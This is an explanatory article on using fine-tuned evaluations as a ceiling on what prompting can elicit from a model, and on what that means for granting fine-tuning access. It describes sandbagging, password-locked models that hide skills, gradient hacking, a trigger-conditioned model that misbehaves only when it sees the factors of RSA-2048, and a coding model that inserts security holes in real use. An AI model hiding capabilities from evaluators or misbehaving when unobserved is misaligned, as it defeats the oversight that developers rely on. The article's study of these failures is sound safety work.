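# Fine-Tuned Capability Tests as a Ceiling on Prompting, and Decisions on Fine-Tuning Access

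## Prompting, fine-tuning and what a capability ceiling is

A fine-tuned capability test estimates the most that a language model could do on a dangerous task. The tester trains a finished model further on that task and measures how well it then performs. The developer treats the score as an approximate ceiling on what users could get out of the original model by writing better prompts. This ceiling helps developers decide, before release, how much protection a model needs and whether customers may train it further themselves.

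A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Typing a question changes the model's input but not its weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes the weights.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. The answer depends on the actor because help with routine laboratory technique may greatly increase what a novice can do while adding nothing to what an expert can do.

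Developers tie the answer to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or limits on access. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies and finds that such thresholds are a shared element. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at High, and already during development for models at Critical. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at Critical in cybersecurity. The framework's wording may change,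 since OpenAI is rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

To apply a threshold, somebody has to establish what the model can do. One prompt that gets a correct answer, repeated often enough to rule out luck, proves that the model can do the task, but a failed prompt doesn't prove that it can't, because a different prompt might work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts just 100 pieces long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. After release, a popular model may have millions of users writing prompts, compared with perhaps a few dozen people on the test team.

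Prompting can fail to reveal a skill that a model has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password could prompt such a model for a week and still underestimate it. The lock is artificial, and the researchers built it because they knew of only a few natural cases in which a model hid an ability from its testers. But milder versions of the problem are common. CSIS notes that scores vary substantially with the prompts, tools, time and expertise used in a test.

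### Finding the error in a laboratory protocol

A harmless task makes the methods easier to compare. The task here is to find the step that would spoil a laboratory protocol, which is a numbered list of instructions for an experiment or analysis. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from genome sequencing. In the correct protocol, the second step aligns the raw sequencing reads to a draft of the genome, so that later steps can correct the draft. In the faulty copy, the second step aligns the draft to itself, which cannot show where the draft is wrong.

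The task has a checkable answer if the tester plants the errors. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a test set of 2,000 protocols made this way, each with a single targeted change: a swapped reagent or parameter, a missing critical step, a contradiction between steps, or an instruction made ambiguous. (It adds a second set of real mistakes, from protocols that student teams wrote for the iGEM biology competition and experts then corrected.)

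Prompting means writing the model's input without changing its weights. The user pastes in the protocol and asks which step is wrong, perhaps adding a few solved examples or an instruction to check each step against the ones before it.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For the protocol task, it might submit the steps one at a time, let the model look up a reagent's data sheet, and run the whole check five times, keeping the most common answer. This doesn't change the model's weights either, so a scaffold is in effect a very elaborate form of prompting.

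Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For instance, someone collects a few thousand protocols with the faulty step marked and explained, and training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce similar answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score attempts but no example answers. The model writes its own analysis of each protocol and flags a step, a program checks whether that step contains the planted error, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

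Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the score on human preferences. For example, biologists might read two explanations of the same error and pick the better one. Usually a second model then learns to predict their choices and scores answers in bulk. RLHF suits questions with no answer key, such as which of two repairs to a protocol is more sensible.

Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance, and all five can be used for this. A model's capability is what it can score on a task with good elicitation, rather than what it scores by default.

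The gap between the two can be large. Shao and colleagues tested models on 2,649 short protocols containing 1,342 faulty steps. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with open weights, found 10.5% of the faulty steps when prompted. A verifier that the researchers trained from the same model found 70.3%, and it raised fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 1.6% of the sound steps against 4.2%. It also beat every prompted model in the comparison, including one listed as GPT-6-luna, which found 56.6%. Someone who had only prompted Llama-3.1-8B would have concluded that it was nearly useless for this work. (Raw accuracy would have hidden the matter altogether. Most steps are sound, so a program that calls every step correct is right 88.5% of the time, which is better than the prompted Llama managed.)

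The verifier was trained on 22,423 labelled protocols, enough data that some of the 60-point gain is probably new skill that the training taught. The experiment can't separate this from skill that a better prompt could have reached. The verifier also started from a version of Llama that already had extra training in writing protocols, and its new output layers gave each step an error score, whereas the prompted model had to answer in text. The 70.3% may therefore be too high an estimate of what prompting could do, but it is about right for what a user with the same data and the right to fine-tune could do.

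The task is harmless, but evaluators of biological risk care about the skill because a novice who follows written instructions tends to get stuck when an experiment fails. OpenAI's framework lists troubleshooting laboratory processes among the skills its biological evaluations cover. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open model, includes results on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes. Four open models scored between 12.5% and 25.0%.

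### When a model will not, and when it cannot

A low score can also come from refusals. Developers train their released models to decline harmful requests, but the training is imprecise. A model might debug a protocol for copying DNA but refuse to debug one for infecting cells with a virus, although the second is no harder and is routine work in many laboratories. If the tester marks refusals as wrong answers, the score reflects both the model's ability and its tendency to refuse. This is a serious mistake in a risk assessment, because an attacker can change that tendency more easily than the ability, either by disguising the request or, with access to training, by removing the refusals.

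Testers avoid this by using a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. The developer keeps it in-house and uses it for measurement. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use roughly this kind of model, with a negligible rate of safety refusals on the relevant tests, and run it at the highest system settings with the best scaffolds available at the time.

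A helpful-only model is convenient because it can be used for every dangerous task on the list, but removing refusals does not guarantee full effort. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists several ways the model might still fall short. Some aversion to harmful tasks may survive the training. The model may imitate how a person would answer even when it has a better method of its own. It may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The analysis also describes an alternative, capability-specific fine-tuning, which trains the model on the dangerous task itself so that training penalises poor answers whatever their cause. This takes more resources, because each capability needs its own training data and run.

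### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the fine-tuned ceiling

A little notation helps here. Write $s(p)$ for the score a model gets with prompt $p$, counting the scaffold as part of the prompt. Let $T$ be the prompts the tester tried and $P$ all those that users could come up with. Since $T$ is only a part of $P$,

$$\max_{p \in T} s(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in P} s(p).$$

The left side is a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this well. For example, gpt-oss-120b's 25.0% on BioLP-Bench is a lower bound, and more effort can raise it. An upper bound is a number $U$ that the right side cannot exceed, so no prompt scores above $U$. Deciding that a model is safe to release requires something like $U$, which prompting alone never supplies.

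The fine-tuned ceiling, a stand-in for $U$, is the score $F$ of a deliberately fine-tuned model, used as an approximate upper bound on what others could elicit. It should work, very roughly, because training adjusts the weights directly towards a high score, while a prompt writer can only try different inputs.

The ceiling is an estimate that rests on three assumptions, any of which can fail. The training must have gone well, with enough data and a signal that rewards the best the model can do. The test must resemble the harm that worries people. And users must not have anything that the tester lacked. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* states that fine-tuning does not help to estimate what a model gains from tools or scaffolds, or from very large training runs that teach it new skills. If $F$ comes from a model tested without web search, it is weak evidence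 of what a user with web search could do. $F$ can also be lower than the best prompted score, because a botched training run can make a model worse.

Developers and their critics disagree about whether to treat a test result as a ceiling on a model's capability. OpenAI's framework regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the whole point of evaluating is to get an upper bound. Redwood Research similarly defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score a model will reach in a particular deployment. OpenAI is right that a measured score only shows what a model can at least do. But a developer who releases a model is betting that no user will get much better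 results than the test did, whether or not it admits this in its policy, so the critics are right that an evaluation should aim for an upper bound.

Redwood Research suggests judging that bet, at least for human misuse, by comparing the testers with the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try, and each contractor is probably more skilled. But the contractors do not outmatch the entire open-source community, which goes on publishing better methods for years. The comparison therefore holds only for a fixed period, and the developer must repeat the test as methods improve. Repeating it is useful only if the developer can still act on the result.

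### What a user can change

Whether the developer can do anything depends on the kind of access it has given. There are four main kinds.

| Access | What the user can change | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting through an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send text to the model) | The prompt, the scaffold, the number of attempts | The weights, filters on inputs and outputs, the account itself |
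| Fine-tuning service | All of that, plus the weights, indirectly, by supplying training data or, where the service offers RL, a scoring rule | The training method, checks on the data, filters on the finished model, the power to withdraw it |
| Gated fine-tuning service | The same, but only for customers or projects the provider has approved | The same, plus the choice of who gets in |
| Open weights | Everything: any training method on any data, and direct edits to the model's internals | Nothing technical once the files are public |

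A fine-tuning service is a hosted product that trains a provider's model on a customer's data while the provider keeps the base weights or runs the training. Restricting the service to approved customers adds no technical limit on what their training can do to the model. The restriction relies on what OpenAI's framework calls trust-based access, the claim that approved customers will not use the model for the harm in question. Supporting that claim requires evidence about the customers, which capability tests do not provide.

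The same fine-tuned score means different things in different rows of this table. For a model behind an API, it is a deliberately pessimistic guess at what users could achieve, because they can only prompt the model and the tester fine-tuned it. For a model with open weights, it is closer to a direct test of what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can do exactly what the tester did, possibly with more data. OpenAI's framework therefore asks for testing to match the expected access, with fine-tuning if the weights will be public. It also lists enabling fine-tuning on an existing model among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date.

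OpenAI put this into practice with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous risk assessment of open weights should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to train gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They report that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

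A provider that wants to rely on such a test needs to know how close the fine-tuned score comes to the best that anyone could get from the model. It also needs to know which decisions it can justifiably base on the score, especially about letting users fine-tune the model themselves.

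## Why fine-tuning should reach whatever prompting reaches

An evaluator who may both train a model and write prompts for it can always choose not to train. The argument for the fine-tuned ceiling starts from there. Write $s(\theta, p)$ for the score of a model with weights $\theta$ and prompt $p$. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights the developer plans to release, and $W$ all the weights the evaluator could reach by training from $\theta_0$. Zero training steps leave the weights where they were, so $\theta_0$ is in $W$, and

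$$B \;=\; \max_{\theta \in W,\; p \in P} s(\theta, p) \;\ge\; \max_{p \in P} s(\theta_0, p).$$

$B$ is the best reachable score, and the right side is the best score prompting alone could get. The inequality holds for every model and task, but it doesn't show that training helps. It also assumes a tester who tries every prompt in $P$, which nobody can do. Testers usually train the model and then ask questions in one plain format. So the argument needs a further step showing that training can replace a clever prompt the tester never thought of.

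### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with that prompt. One copy of the model (the teacher) gets the prompt and a question. A second copy (the student) gets only the question, and training adjusts its weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), early versions from 2021 and 2022 moved a fixed text, such as a list of principles or a persona, into the weights, and later work did the same with the teacher's reasoning.

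How much score can the student lose? Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the prompted model gives answer $y$, and $\pi'(y)$ the probability that the tuned model gives it without the prompt. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi') = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |\pi(y) - \pi'(y)|.$$

Suppose this distance is at most $\delta$, and a grader gives each answer a score $g(y)$ between 0 and 1. Then

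$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[g] = \sum_y g(y)\,\bigl(\pi(y) - \pi'(y)\bigr) \;\le \sum_{y:\,\pi(y) > \pi'(y)} \bigl(\pi(y) - \pi'(y)\bigr) = \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi') \le \delta.$$

The middle inequality covers the worst case, in which every answer the tuned model gives less often than the prompted model earns full marks and every answer it gives more often earns nothing. In the protocol task, for instance, the prompted model might flag the faulty second step 80% of the time and the tuned model 77% of the time, with the other 3 percentage points going to the fifth step. The distance and the loss in score are both 0.03. If $\delta$ holds on average over the test questions, the bound holds for the average score.

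Training usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rather than total variation itself. KL divergence also measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match. The two measures are related by Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Guaranteeing $\delta = 0.03$ this way requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0018 over a whole answer, which is an average of less than four millionths per word-piece for an answer of 500 word-pieces. This standard is very demanding, but the guarantee covers every possible grader, including one who marks down a synonym. If the grader only looks at which step the model flagged, two models can still score the same even when they word their explanations quite differently.

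Experiments are a better guide than the inequality to the size of the gap in practice. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) moved sets of worked examples into the weights of a Llama 3 model and tested it on six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Without the examples in its prompt, the tuned model came within 1.4% of the accuracy the original model reached with them. For prompts that gave instructions, such as always to sound sad, it came within 8%. Training often took as little as five minutes, and stopping it early produced a model that only partly followed the prompt.

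Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned models that did better than the prompted ones. The model being tuned (the student) writes its own answers, and training moves each word towards what the prompted teacher would have written at that point, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes. For mathematics and two puzzle games, the prompt was a list of lessons a model had drawn from earlier attempts. For medical questions, it was a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) that other researchers had optimised.

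| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | After distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% |

The last column probably overstates how well the method works. In the mathematics and game experiments, as Ye and colleagues point out, the student practised on problems that the prompted model never saw. They also saved the model every two steps in these experiments and kept the version with the highest test accuracy, which favours versions that scored well by chance. Each game test had only 128 boards, so the 5.5-point lead on Sokoban comes to seven boards. Still, the argument here requires only that the tuned model can roughly match the prompted one, and the results of both papers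 support that.

The transfer has to be deliberate, though. *P^2O* (2026) describes a method for improving prompts and weights together, and compares two ways of training on hard problems with a helpful template. If the model sees the template while training adjusts its answers, it gets better at answering with the template, but nothing explicitly carries the improvement over to questions without it. An evaluator who trains with a prompt should therefore keep it in place when testing.

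### Feedback instead of guesswork

Distillation starts from a known prompt, so the evaluator can't use it on the prompts they are worried about, which are the ones nobody on the team has thought of. But distillation does show that for each such prompt there are probably weights that do about as well without it. The evaluator still has to find those weights, or others at least as good.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent. Suppose the model assigns a 10% probability to the step in a protocol that is actually faulty. The gradient has one entry for each weight, showing which way to change that weight to raise the probability and how quickly the probability would rise with a small change. Training uses the gradient to adjust all the weights at once, then moves on to the next protocol. A prompt writer gets much less information. If adding "compare each step with the one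 before" raises the score from 41% to 43%, the writer learns that the change helped a little, and has to guess what to try next.

The contrast is less stark when software writes the prompts, because some programs use gradients to choose words. But a program can't move halfway from one word to another. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a model and a task for which a good enough prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Just deciding whether such a prompt exists is therefore as hard as the puzzle, even for a task with a single question.

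That result is about the worst case, so little should rest on it. Training a neural network to the lowest possible error is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people routinely train neural networks. The reason to expect gradient descent to beat prompt writing is that it uses far more information from each example and has an excellent record in practice.

### What prompts and prefixes can express

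The argument so far would be much weaker if a prompt could produce behaviour that no change of weights could. Theorists have mostly studied the opposite possibility, that changing weights can produce behaviour that prompts can't.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares text prompts with two methods that fall between prompting and fine-tuning. A language model turns each word-piece into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Soft prompting places trained vectors, which need not correspond to any words, in front of the question. Prefix-tuning does the same at every layer of the network. Neither method changes the model's own weights. The paper ranks the three by what they can express. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, and every soft prompt is also a prefix, but the reverse isn't true.

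Text prompts are the weakest because there are only finitely many of any given length. In a language with three words, where the prompt, question and answer are each one word long, there are $3^3 = 27$ ways to assign an answer to each question. A fixed model can produce at most three of them, one for each prompt. A soft prompt can take infinitely many values, and Petrov and colleagues construct a model in which a single trained vector can select any of the 27.

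Full fine-tuning can do more again, because it can change what the model attends to. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position in the text collects information from other positions. It spreads its attention over them in shares that add up to one. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$ of the question. If a prefix takes a share $a_i$ for itself, what remains is

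$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - a_i).$$

Adding a prefix reduces the model's attention to every part of the text after it by the same factor. If the model attended three times as much to step 1 of a protocol as to step 4 without a prefix, it still does with any prefix. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can reverse the ratio.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer that they had trained to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning reached 0%. (The fine-tuned model also scored 0% on ascending order, which it had done at 91% before.)

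It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. The formula covers a single layer, and a prefix can change attention in later layers, though less freely than new weights can. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments used toy problems. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix-tuning significantly changed attention patterns in real language models but still performed badly, and concludes that fixed attention isn't the explanation for the poor performance. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since moving attention onto the prefix changes the overall pattern but not the ratios within the question.

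Other papers seem to contradict this by proving that prompting is universal. *Ask, and it shall be given* shows that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a follow-up by Petrov's group, shows that prefix-tuning one attention unit is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) goes further, using a very simple transformer with random weights. For any function in a certain class of smooth functions, there is almost surely a soft prompt that makes the model approximate it, and longer prompts allow better approximations.

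The two kinds of theorem are compatible because most universality proofs choose the model's weights so that some prompt exists for every function, whereas a developer wants to know what prompts can do to one particular model, trained to predict text. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) contains both kinds of result. It shows that prompt tuning can adapt a specially built transformer to any task in a broad class, but also that there are datasets that a transformer with given weights cannot learn with any soft prompt, however long. A review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), adds that the 2024 proof shows only that a suitable prefix exists, not that training could find it. The random-weights result is harder to dismiss as a special construction, but it too concerns trained vectors rather than text.

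For text, the limits look firmer. Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers from prompts of reasonable length. They also prove that a model that fails without a prompt rarely succeeds with one much shorter than the task, and that a prompt that is much too long tends to produce the same answer to every question of a given length. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. It treats a prompt as evidence from which the model infers what kind of text it is continuing. It finds that no prompt, however long, can get the model to perform some target tasks, which therefore require changing the weights.

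Fine-tuning can in principle match prompting whether prompting is limited or nearly universal, so the ceiling doesn't depend much on which side is right. If prompting is limited, fine-tuning can reach everything prompting can and more, so the fine-tuned score may overstate what prompt writers could achieve. If prompting is nearly universal, the two can reach much the same capabilities.

### Switching on skills from pre-training

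Researchers often picture fine-tuning as switching on skills that the model acquired in pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. In a small example, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer on four number tasks (two kinds of sorting, adding one, and adding two) without showing in the input which task to do. It did each about a quarter of the time. Adding a short prefix raised its accuracy above 90% on whichever task they chose, by selecting a skill the model already had.

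A longer prefix on a larger model could also combine skills. It reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one, a combination the model had never seen. But it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which required a new skill. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to the weights, did learn this task, reaching 92% in a smaller model. A prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

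Fine-tuning can bring out skills a model already has, and it can also teach new ones. A short run on a little data mostly brings out existing skills, so its score is a fairly close guide to what prompting could reach. A run on tens of thousands of labelled examples, like the one behind the protocol verifier, may also teach the model a lot. Its score is then a safer ceiling on prompting, but it may be further above what prompting could reach.

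Prefix-tuning might give a tighter ceiling, because it includes every text prompt placed before the question and seems less able than full fine-tuning to teach the model anything new. Petrov and colleagues suggest using it as a diagnostic, since a model that fails a task after prefix-tuning probably lacks one of the skills the task needs. But their analysis doesn't fully cover prompts that come after the question, and prefix-tuning doesn't help if training fails to find a good prefix.

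### Where the argument leaks

Everything above concerns $B$, the best reachable score, but an evaluator never observes $B$. The evaluator observes $F$, the score from one training run or a handful of them. Write $M$ for the best prompted score, which the evaluator doesn't observe either. The argument establishes that

$$M \le B \quad\text{and}\quad F \le B.$$

$F$ and $M$ are both below the same third number, but that doesn't determine which of them is larger. If $F < M$, the supposed ceiling is below what a user can get by prompting.

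For example, suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 55% or more on a test of dangerous troubleshooting. With a prompt that nobody on the team has tried, the model would score 62%. Context distillation could move that prompt into the weights with $\delta = 0.03$, so fine-tuning can reach at least 59% without any special prompt. But the team makes only one fine-tuning run, with a poorly chosen learning rate (the size of each training step), and gets 48%. It reports 48% as the fine-tuned ceiling and concludes that the model is seven points below the threshold. The team releases the model without the stronger safeguards, and some months later a user finds the prompt that scores 62%.

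Every step of the theoretical argument holds in this story. Fine-tuning could have reached 59%, and the team just didn't get there.

Ye and colleagues report a real example of this. Their model scored 53.9% on Sokoban when trained with the teacher's weights fixed. When they let the teacher change along with the student, training became unstable and the score was 18.8%. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 48.4% with the lessons in its prompt. A tester who had run only the second setup would have reported a ceiling of 18.8%, and a user with the right prompt would have beaten it by almost 30 points.

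By the zero-steps argument, the evaluator should also test the original model with the best prompts available and report whichever score is higher. This takes little extra work and would have caught the Sokoban failure, provided the tester had the lessons. It would also catch a fine-tuning run that damaged the model. It would not solve the problem of the untried prompt in the invented example. If the team's own best prompt had scored 51%, the reported score would still have been 51%, which is under the threshold.

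### Whose effort the test has to beat

The leak closes only with an extra assumption, that the evaluator's effort beats the effort of the people it stands for. Let $Q$ be the prompts that attackers will actually find, a much smaller set than all those they could conceivably write. The evaluator needs

$$F \;\ge\; \max_{p \in Q} s(\theta_0, p).$$

This asks for less than reaching $B$. A mediocre training run is good enough if the attackers' prompts are worse.

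Testers can't match what users find by prompting through hours of work alone. A million users who spend five minutes each on a task put in about 83,000 hours, while twenty testers working full-time for a month put in about 3,200. The testers have to make up the difference with better tools, mainly fine-tuning, which achieves more per hour than guessing at prompts. They also have a model without refusals and know what they are looking for, whereas most of the million users aren't trying to make a weapon. But a good prompt is easy to copy, so an attacker can use one that someone else discovered.

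If users can also fine-tune, the evaluator loses most of this advantage. The evaluator then needs better data, more computing power or more skill at training than the attackers, and a careless fine-tuning run is much harder to excuse.

Comparing effort makes more sense when the danger is a person than when it is the model itself. Joshua Clymer's analysis for Redwood Research separates the two cases. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave in use, when something in its real inputs triggers behaviour that the test inputs didn't. For example, a model that writes code for a company might insert security holes when it takes the work to be real. In both cases the developer replaces something it doesn't trust with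 a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, called a "bounding adversary". The stand-in for a human attacker is a red team, made up of testers who play the attacker, and the stand-in for the model is a version trained to show its most dangerous behaviour.

The techniques overlap, but the evidence needed is different, because when the concern is the model itself, there is no one whose effort the developer has to exceed. The developer has to show that the training examples would bring out whatever makes the model underperform on the test, and that training would then remove it.

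Clymer tentatively suggests why training could do this quickly. If the test tasks closely resemble the real ones, the two may differ only in an odd request in the test and a few cues that the model is in real use. Training might only need to suppress the effect of the request and reproduce the effect of the cues, which shouldn't take many steps. He offers this as a plausible baseline and doesn't claim that training works that way.

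### Testing ability and testing inclination

The most influential argument for trusting fine-tuned tests concerns this second problem. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model could copy itself to another server, while an alignment evaluation might test whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

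Ordinary tests without training are weak for both purposes once models can recognise a test. Nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that aims to look harmless can give one. Testers could try to disguise the test, but a cautious model could treat everything as a test until it saw something that testers can't produce. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Testers couldn't trigger the misbehaviour, because nobody has managed to factor that published number.

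Fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to hide a capability. In Hubinger's example, the evaluator randomly splits a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. If the model knows the answers but withholds them, training penalizes its wrong answers and so pushes it towards giving the right ones. To keep withholding them, the model would have to interfere with the training process itself, which is called gradient hacking and which Hubinger expects to be very hard.

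The same method can't test alignment. After a model is trained on a task, it does the task because of the training, so its behaviour no longer shows what it would have done by default. For example, if a model is trained to answer weapons questions, its answers show that it is able to answer them, but not whether it was inclined to before the training.

In the simple scheme that Hubinger sketches, a developer first uses capability tests to find out whether the next model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. If it couldn't, the developer can go ahead without settling what the model would try to do. In 2023 Hubinger thought that most models still couldn't cause a catastrophe, and that developers could therefore rely mostly on capability tests for the time being. That is harder to maintain now that OpenAI has announced, in *Path to Astra*, that it places Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity,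 because a fine-tuned test can clear a model only if the model is too weak to be dangerous.

Hubinger would trust the split-dataset version almost completely until models are well beyond human ability. This seems too generous, even if gradient hacking is as hard as he thinks. Redwood Research is more worried about what it calls boring failures, such as too few demonstrations, or human demonstrations that teach the model a worse method than its own. Neither involves deception, and both leave $F$ too low, as the poor run did in the invented example. How likely they are depends on the kind of feedback used in training.

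## What demonstrations, checkable rewards and human preferences can bring out

A tester who fine-tunes a model can show it good answers, let a program score its attempts, or have people compare them. According to Joshua Clymer's analysis for Redwood Research, all three methods require that the model get a higher loss or a lower reward when it underperforms. If a mediocre answer scores as well as the model's best one, training does not push the model to give its best.

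### Copying demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, such as a protocol and an expert's note on its faulty step. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{demo}}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

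Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights answers $x$ with $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the demonstrations, $p_{\text{demo}}$. The loss falls as the model gives the demonstrated answers a higher probability. The loss on the expert's note is 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 10%, and 0.22 if the probability is 80%.

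Training on demonstrations is stable and takes little compute, because the demonstrations stay the same throughout, every token provides a correction, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. It is especially good at teaching the form of a task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models after pre-training, describes a search agent that needed some supervised fine-tuning before its attempts were well-formed enough to be graded during reinforcement learning.

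The loss is lowest when the model gives the same answers as the demonstrators, in the same proportions. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* says that a model trained by imitation can at best become as good as its demonstrator. That is slightly too strict, because imitation can average out scattered mistakes. Suppose 60% of experts flag the right step in a protocol and the other 40% spread their guesses over the remaining steps. A perfect imitator gives the right step a 60% probability, so it beats the typical expert if it always reports its most probable answer. But imitation can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

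Clymer's condition for human demonstrations is that people can show actions as effective as those the model could take in use. This condition is easier to meet because a person can spend a week preparing a demonstration of something an AI agent does in five minutes. But the best method for a model may not be one that a person would use. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent that learned from records of the humans' work would learn to check its score less often and could do worse.

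Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, measured a loss of this kind, although their demonstrator was a stronger AI model. They tested a small coding model, Qwen3-Coder, on seven office tasks, such as auditing a payroll. First they let software revise the scaffold to suit Qwen, which raised its average success from 29.2% to 78.0%. The stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 93.6% with the same scaffold. They then fine-tuned Qwen on a mixture of Gemini's successful runs and Qwen's own, and Qwen's average fell to 63.1%. It got worse on all seven tasks, by between 4 and 30 points.

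The fine-tuned model learned to use a helpful recipe for multi-step calculations, which appeared in 76.1% of its runs, up from 30.8%. But it also picked up Gemini's way of planning, which it couldn't carry out, and planning errors rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of its failures. In one payroll audit it worked out the right answer, then kept rechecking it and never submitted anything. Under the original plain scaffold, the same fine-tuning method raised success from 29.2% to 35.5%, so imitation did harm by disrupting a good fit between model and scaffold. When the researchers instead had Gemini rewrite only the step where one of Qwen's own attempts went wrong, the average was 79.7%. This avoided the loss, though the gain is small enough to be chance.

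Reporting 63.1% as the ceiling would have understated what the same model could do without fine-tuning by 15 points. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that training on reasoning written by another model can reduce capability, though most of the evidence comes from one science benchmark.

Imitation is not always weak, however. Li and Liu argue that its limits come from the demonstrations rather than the loss. A tester can collect demonstrations from a long search, a model with better tools, or the rare successes among a model's own attempts. But imitation can't produce a method that appears in none of the demonstrations.

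### Rewarding answers that a program can check

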